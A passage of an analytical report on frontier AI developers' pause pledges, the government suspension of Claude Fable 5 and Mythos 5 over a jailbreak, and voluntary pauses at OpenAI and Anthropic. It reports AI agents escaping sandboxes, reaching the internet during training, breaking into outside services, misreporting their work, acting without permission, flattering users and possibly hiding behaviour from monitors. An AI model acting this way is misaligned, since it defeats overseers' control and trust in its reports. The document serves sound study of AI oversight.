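| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay |
| At least one competitor is close behind or ahead and is careless, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

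The last row describes a fairly ordinary race. It covers the cases left over when the other conditions fail, and it isn't in the appendix. The appendix also puts the burden of proof on the case for delay. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, whose work is largely secret, so doubt about them releases it from the promise. In 2025, by contrast, doubt about its own models led Anthropic to add safeguards.

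Readers noticed that little of Anthropic's earlier promise to pause was left. In April 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.1 of its framework, which clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought fit. This did not address the complaint that it was no longer obliged to pause.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in the post announcing version 3.0. It had expected the thresholds to give clear signals that it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models reached what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before the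 trials end.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would take the dangers more seriously as models improved. It says they turned to competitiveness and economic growth instead, and that discussion of safety made little progress at the US federal level. Without government help, some safeguards for more dangerous models might be impossible. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

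Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

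This can be a good reason to break off a pause, even for a company that cares about everyone's losses equally. The earlier illustration, in which a shutdown cost society $2.9bn and prevented an expected $5bn of harm, assumed that the harm would end with the model. If customers simply moved to a competitor's equally dangerous model, much of the harm would remain, and the shutdown would be worth its cost only if it prevented at least 58 per cent of the $5bn. Competitors may not behave this way. Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and says it wants to prepare for it.

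### The dispute over version 3

Holden Karnofsky defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), on the day of its release. He had advocated the changes within Anthropic, and he thinks that specific, binding-sounding commitments were a mistake. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. But he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself in advance.

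Some readers got this impression from Anthropic's own staff. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled asking employees about an older, vaguer promise not to push forward what AI can do. In almost every conversation, they told him that the policy, unlike that promise, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whom he had found clear and consistent. Another participant disputed that exception because Karnofsky had once written a report recommending if-then commitments.

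People may feel cheated when a company changes a policy they relied on, even if it had the right to change it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026), Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Since Anthropic wasn't going to keep the promises, he gives it credit for announcing the change in advance, but he expects the change to make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

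In a second post, *Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz judges the new policy as if the old one had never existed. He calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time, and its central requirement is a "strong argument" whose strength Anthropic mostly judges itself, so outsiders have to trust the company. He expects the policy to influence what Anthropic does, particularly through the Risk Reports and the decisions that need the trust's approval. But if Anthropic is ahead of others and doesn't at least match the rules it recommends to them, he agrees with policy analyst Peter Wildeford that voluntary self-government has largely failed.

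GovAI's researchers note that such frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic counts this among its policy's successes, along with the similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months of its own. These effects outlast the pledge, but the procedures for testing and reporting are the part that spread. The resulting laws do not settle whether a company will stop.

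The argument resumed in the autumn, when Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, published a list of complaints about Anthropic that included version 3. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with his own list, which included supporting a Californian safety law, filtering biology questions very strictly, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a great deal. They show that the company will sometimes give up money for safety when it agrees with the reason, but they don't help anyone predict when it will do so again.

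### The first threshold under the new rules

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met its current threshold for automated AI research. In February it had struggled to rule out a different threshold, about entry-level work. Under version 3.1's definition, the current threshold is met if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double its normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example of doubling, if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI development by nine, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81 (nine times nine).

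Anthropic disclosed the decision in a stock-market filing on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. On 9 November, it had published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest model, which concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerned a single model, while the claim to have met the threshold concerned a trend.

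Waiting for proof would have been worse, because by the time tests show that progress has doubled, the research behind it is already finished. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check than test results. In an August report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read the unpublished version and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that it hadn't. By November the decision rested on forecasts, some of which Anthropic had kept confidential to avoid helping competitors.

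Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if a model crossed a threshold without the matching safeguards. The current policy requires a delay only if Anthropic can also show that no competitor will soon have such a model, or that all competitors who do are safer than it is. Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications". UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report on an earlier version of the filing, says Anthropic was considering another change to the policy to keep humans in control of how it develops frontier models.

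On 30 November, within three weeks of meeting a threshold that no longer obliged it to stop, Anthropic voluntarily paused some of its work. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), it held back the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. Amodei called the training delay a proactive step and said no particular security or safety risk had prompted it. No deployed model went offline. The pause is the best evidence so far for Karnofsky's view that the company can act responsibly without binding itself. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if a pause had to last until the safeguards were good enough, however long that took.

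### Was the pledge ever credible?

Anthropic never faced a case in which the old policy clearly required a long pause, so nobody knows whether it would have kept its pledge. It did meet less demanding commitments, such as the ASL-3 safeguards, which it said came at a reasonable cost to the company. It then rewrote the pledge before the more demanding commitments took effect, and said it had done so deliberately.

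That sequence is what one would expect from time inconsistency, but it could also have an innocent explanation. Under Kydland and Prescott's argument, a promiser can respond to new evidence as long as its rule provides for this. The ambiguity of the tests was new, at least in its extent, but Anthropic says it recognised from the start that the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. So the pledge always depended on what others did. The early versions did mention reckless competitors as a reason for relaxing the rules, but a reader could not have known that the pledge would also lapse if governments were slow.

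Anthropic also had little to lose by revising the pledge. Its board could approve the change after consulting the trust, no outside party held a bond, and no customer could sue. The main penalty was damage to its reputation among people who care about AI safety. By late November, Fortune was reporting mounting criticism from that community, which *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes as once the company's closest ally. Investors seem to have minded less. Nine months after version 3.0, the stock market valued Anthropic at $2 trillion on its first day of trading. However sincerely Anthropic meant the pledge, it was not a credible commitment by the standard that Schelling's house buyer meets with his $5,000 bet.

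The conditional pledge is more honest because it states roughly when Anthropic won't stop. Customers, governments and rival companies can plan better around a weak promise they understand than a strong one that may be withdrawn. The pledge would be more useful if its conditions were easier to check. A competitor that is careful so that Anthropic will hold back can't find out whether Anthropic considers the competitor's evidence strong enough.

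But Anthropic's reasons for making the promise conditional don't apply equally to every danger. If a model is dangerous because of its biology capabilities, a competitor's model may soon match them, and withdrawing the first achieves little. If a model hijacks other users' requests, as in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario, the fault is specific to that model, and taking it offline removes the danger whatever anyone else does. Anthropic dropped version 2.2's promise to replace such a model with a safer one along with the pledge to pause, although the argument about competitors doesn't justify dropping the replacement promise. Anthropic could restore it for faults of this kind without promising anything about the race with competitors.

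## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 less than four months after the company dropped its rule for withdrawing a released model. Anthropic had released both on 9 June 2026. They use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

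Fable 5 was for the general public and came with safeguards against its use for hacking. Small AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and block any that looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), describes Mythos 5 as the same model without those classifiers. Only a small group of vetted organisations received it, and they use it to find weaknesses in software before attackers do.

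A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff, the US and British governments, and private firms spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before the launch. None found a "universal" jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one, and that narrower jailbreaks would turn up sooner.

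### A report from Amazon

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak. Amazon has invested at least $13bn in Anthropic and resells its models. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

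Officials already distrusted Anthropic. The government had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

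The dispute over the access list may explain why the government acted against both models. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 had no classifiers to bypass, so the organisations using it didn't need a jailbreak.

### Friday 12 June

On Friday, officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models down, and it did neither that afternoon. The two sides disagree about how the request was made. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes and provided no details of the threat. A senior White House official described "begging them for hours" in a Politico report summarised in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*.

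Amodei took part in three calls with senior officials and argued that they had misunderstood what Amazon had found. Omni's *Källa*, a Swedish summary of the same Politico report, cites White House sources as saying that he refused to stop the model and asked to see evidence. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that the government acted "reluctantly" after Amodei "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026).

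At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a government licence to make either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

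Anthropic's compliance is poor evidence that it would keep a voluntary promise to shut down a model, because it was obeying an order backed by criminal penalties. Its refusal earlier in the day is also poor evidence that it would break such a promise, because it did not believe the model was dangerous and no longer had a withdrawal rule to break. The promise would be tested only if a developer accepted that its model was dangerous and was still free to leave it running. The refusal does show how a dispute about evidence can prevent a voluntary shutdown. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's interest in a new product influenced its reading of Amazon's report.

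### How quickly access ended

Notices from that night show roughly how the withdrawal spread. The outage tracker IsDown copied Anthropic's notice in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and AWS's in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Pingoru, a similar site, recorded notices from two companies that had built Fable 5 into their products, in *Notion incident* (2026) and *Netlify incident* (2026). The times below assume that IsDown uses Coordinated Universal Time, which fits the press reports.

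| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the letter |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| 11:04 pm | Notion announces that it has disabled Fable 5 |
| Saturday, 4:25 am | Netlify reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing |

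Anthropic therefore took about three and a half hours to announce the suspension, and access ended about an hour later. Anthropic probably spent some of that time deciding how to comply, so the technical work may have taken less time.

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, its fallback model. Cloud companies also had to cut off access. AWS sold Fable 5 through Bedrock, its own service for AI models, and through a version of Anthropic's platform. Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions. The model also became unavailable on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

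The effect on a customer's product depended on how the customer had set it up. Notion, which makes software for notes and office work, moved its customers' automated agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. At Netlify, which hosts websites, requests to Fable 5 failed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig published a guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that advised affected companies to look for all tools that could send requests to the models, including tools from outside suppliers, and to disable or reroute them.

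The suspension is strong evidence that a developer can withdraw a closed frontier model worldwide within an evening, even when other companies resell it. But the conditions were favourable, because few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days and Anthropic had a recent model ready to replace it.

### What the suspension cost

Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for what the suspension cost Anthropic or its customers. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that doesn't show how many used it or what they lost. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. He did not claim that a patient had come to harm. In an open letter reported by Gizmodo, security professionals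 complained that Americans could no longer use the models to defend their own systems.

Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales of its newest product while preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) wrote that the risk of another shutdown could threaten those plans. Anthropic's high stock-market valuation that autumn suggests investors didn't see lasting damage, though many other things affected the price.

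There is little sign that rivals gained much. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in late June only to a small group of government-approved partners, and that Google's next large model missed its planned June launch. Neither company could offer Anthropic's customers a new flagship model at the time. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, claims that Chinese competitors gained ground, but no published sales or usage figures seem to confirm this.

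The suspension may have done more harm to foreign customers' trust. Nolan quotes several European politicians who saw it as a reason to develop their own AI. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe argued that if others control your infrastructure, they can unplug it. If European companies respond by keeping a second supplier ready, Anthropic will lose some business, but its next shutdown will disrupt them less.

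### What the jailbreak could do

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models.

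Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only what it calls the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but its conclusion received some outside support. It had shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending software need AI to answer.

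The government's case also depends on how capable the model behind the safeguards is. Officials told Axios that they didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none was as capable as Mythos. A gap in a weak model's safeguards exposes only a weak model, but Fable 5's safeguards restrict access to a model that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's tests show that the technique had exposed nothing special so far, but they can't rule out that a more skilled attacker would have got further with it.

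An unnamed official told Politico that the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings and seen sufficient evidence of a serious vulnerability. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company. Outsiders can't give either claim much weight without the underlying evidence.

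Anthropic reports a later finding in its favor, that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and considered them "extraordinarily strong". If the report is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led the department to act.

### An unusual use of export law

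Lutnick used a procedure that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Under export rules, giving certain technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether someone who sends a model a question and gets an answer has received technology under these rules. The user never sees the model's weights or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't alone count as receiving it.

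The government could reply that access does give away some of the technology, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers to copy the first one's abilities. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules also exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, which a determined expert can sometimes turn back into source code. It also notes that Lutnick's order covered nearly every foreigner but relied on a provision about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China.

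Other lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and are meant for products like frontier models, which have both civilian and military uses. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. A software company sued over the order on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later.

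Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected that this order was a misunderstanding and that the process was neither transparent nor "grounded in technical facts". The letter gave no details of the danger, and the government had presented its evidence only verbally. Just Security noted in the first days that officials had published neither the order nor the reason for it. The timing also puzzled critics, because ten days earlier President Trump had ordered his agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing models before release, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts.

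### The return of the models

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. The first talks ended after two days without a result.

On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which allowed Anthropic to give the model to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. According to Bove, the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the danger depends on who is using the model, because Anthropic could check the organisations on a list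 but not everyone who might open an account.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July. The cloud companies took longer, and AWS was still working to restore the model that week.

Anthropic had made one technical change, a new classifier that it trained with the government's help. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases, and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. As a result, Fable 5 now also turns away more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government had accepted imperfect protection, as it probably had to if the model was ever to return.

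Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what other tools already offer;
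- how many kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how little work is needed to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic says it will start to deploy countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the jailbreak's severity. It doesn't say that these would include withdrawing the model. The promise also applies only after the severity is confirmed, and on 12 June the two sides were still arguing about how severe the jailbreak was.

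### Stopping before the facts are clear

Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new models, because every model has such weaknesses. The problem would remain even if the government applied this standard only to models as capable as Mythos, because rivals will reach that level too and their safeguards will also have gaps. A usable rule has to distinguish a serious jailbreak from a trivial one, and on 12 June the industry and the government had not agreed on how to do so.

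Stopping may have been right even though Amazon's finding now looks minor. Officials had to decide before anyone had finished testing it, and even a sound policy of stopping early will produce many false alarms. The better objection is that the stop lasted too long. Anthropic had already told the public on 12 June that other models could find the same vulnerabilities, and government testers could have started checking that claim the same evening. If they had confirmed it within days, a short stop would have been a precaution that did little harm. In the earlier illustration, stopping first was worthwhile for the developer only if the investigation took less than about eleven days, but the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

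A shorter, voluntary shutdown might also have been better for Anthropic. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if the company had "moved to fix or pause access". The source had an interest in blaming Anthropic, and the company says it had only 90 minutes and no details. But a developer that expects the government to force a long shutdown has a selfish reason to start a short one itself.

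Milder measures might have dealt with the danger with less disruption. Anthropic could perhaps have sent every request related to software security to Opus 4.8 while it trained the new classifier, and left Fable 5 running for everything else. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has neither a trusted process for assessing such risks nor proportionate remedies for them, so officials resort to blunt ones.

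A heavy response to disputed evidence also affects how much evidence the government will see next time. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. After Amazon's researchers reported a flaw, a product that Amazon sold and had invested in was suspended three days after its launch. A developer that finds a similar flaw in its own model now has a reason to fix it quietly. If the government learns of fewer flaws, it will be slower to recognise one that does justify a shutdown.

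## Withdrawals and pauses that developers chose themselves

Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline under threat of criminal penalties, so that episode is weak evidence of what developers do when they are free to choose. Better evidence comes from the withdrawals and pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic chose themselves between April 2025 and November 2026. Two of these removed something the public was using, and both involved GPT-4o, then the main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The others affected internal work, tests by outside partners, or unreleased models.

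### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

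OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to give more high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new score weakened the effect of the main one, which had kept flattery in check. Other changes that had each looked good separately may also have contributed to the flattery.

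Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But the company had no test for flattery, the update did well on existing tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI decided to launch based on the favourable results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Anthropic cut off Fable 5 in one evening. It may have been faster because its fallback model was already serving users, while OpenAI had to bring back a version it had just replaced.

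OpenAI withdrew a harmful version within about five days of starting to release it, without any government ordering it to. But few withdrawals could be easier, because the previous version did the same work and customers had had no time to build anything that depended on the new one. The withdrawal probably cost OpenAI almost nothing. It counts slightly in OpenAI's favour that it gave up a version its test users had liked, since a company that cared only about ratings would have kept it.

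OpenAI also promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and user ratings were good. Sixteen months later, it had a model that the promise covered.

### The model that users wanted back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. The retirement was commercial, since GPT-5 was meant to replace the older models. Many users protested that they had lost a model whose manner they liked, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026.

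After the April rollback, OpenAI had already noticed that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before. Someone who confides in a model may not regard a more capable one as a substitute. In an emergency shutdown, the developer's loss depends on how many customers accept the fallback model. The illustration assumed that a fallback would keep 70 per cent of revenue, but a developer can't know the real figure until it withdraws the original model.

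The reversal is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would give in to protests during an emergency. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so it had little reason to refuse customers who were willing to pay. It would have had a stronger reason to refuse if it had removed the model for being dangerous. Customers would have protested just as quickly, though, and a developer planning for a shutdown should expect that.

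### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 involved a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group of staff were using it when it began to get around restrictions. In one case, it had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its enclosed environment and then posted them on a public website. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it.

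OpenAI paused internal access after several such incidents and disclosed the pause on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The paper reports that, before restoring access to a limited group, the company turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long jobs, and added a monitor that follows each job from start to finish. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old safeguards had. OpenAI judged that the ones it missed were minor.

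The new monitor can halt a session, but the user then decides whether the work should continue. The user wants the work done and so has a reason to let it continue, as a chief executive does, on a larger scale, when deciding whether to shut down a profitable model. OpenAI says it has been adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often without making it weaker.

The next pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also got into four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon provided a safer, more limited way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

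OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this training, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards successful attempts. Agents learn to use computers this way, which gives them chances to do things they shouldn't during training. OpenAI wrote that it held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once its new security requirements were in place.

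OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount. It estimates that ongoing monitoring of the models takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored work, though this varies a lot between jobs.

Fortune reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers during the pause. On 3 September, six days after restarting the large run and within two months of the break-in, the company released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards on the public version. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the most capable the company had broadly deployed, and as its first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking.

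### The September pause

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training run that should have had no live access to it, and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. It also decided not to resume training the model responsible, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported.

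This was the broadest of OpenAI's pauses, and it was slow to start. In August, the company had set a rule for its most serious alerts, under which staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. In September, OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and this left people unsure whether it should have stopped at all. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, which was five times the limit if the rule applied to that alert.

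Confusion was enough to cause the delay, even though no customer was using this model and stopping one training run would not have cost OpenAI any sales. A faster switch, such as the Control Room that OpenAI announced in November, would not have prevented the delay.

OpenAI decided that before resuming training, it would confirm that it had closed the gap and attack its own defences to look for others. Teams of AI agents carried out the attacks and found previously unknown flaws in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside world, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed these flaws and cut its frontier models off from the internet during training. It intends to keep them offline until it considers its safeguards adequate.

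Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the pause from the day of the incident, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause later, so most of the affected work stopped for less than 11 days.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training more than three weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a withdrawn model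 should return only after an independent review, whereas OpenAI set the conditions for ending this pause and decided itself that it had met them.

### The release that OpenAI gave up

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the release in late September. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Korea Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* that the model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and sometimes acted without the user's permission. A different model had caused the training pause.

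In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block a launch over deception or unreliability, and here it blocked one for much the same reasons. Jain did not cite the promise in the interview, so it may have played no part in the decision. But the decision was consistent with the promise, and it involved an important product.

Researchers who commented on the decision mostly approved of it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision too, but told the Science Media Centre, for its *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, that such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault may not fix the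 underlying cause.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers therefore got their improved model two and a half to seven weeks later than OpenAI had planned, depending on when in October the original would have come out. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. It lost whatever extra business the better model would have brought in during the delay, but a shutdown would also have put its existing revenue at risk.

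Even a short delay came at a bad time for OpenAI. The company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and competing with Anthropic for business customers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, presents the training pause and the shelved release as examples of how the company paces its work.

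### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's pauses that summer followed incidents it had disclosed in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. The company also halted outside organisations' hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly halted its own.

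The training pause covered some of the simulated environments in which models practise tasks. Anthropic told Axios that it needed time to install live monitoring and to make the environments harder to escape from (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). If a model gets a lower reward whenever the monitor catches it, training may teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of avoiding it. Anthropic says it modified its monitoring classifier to avoid encouraging this.

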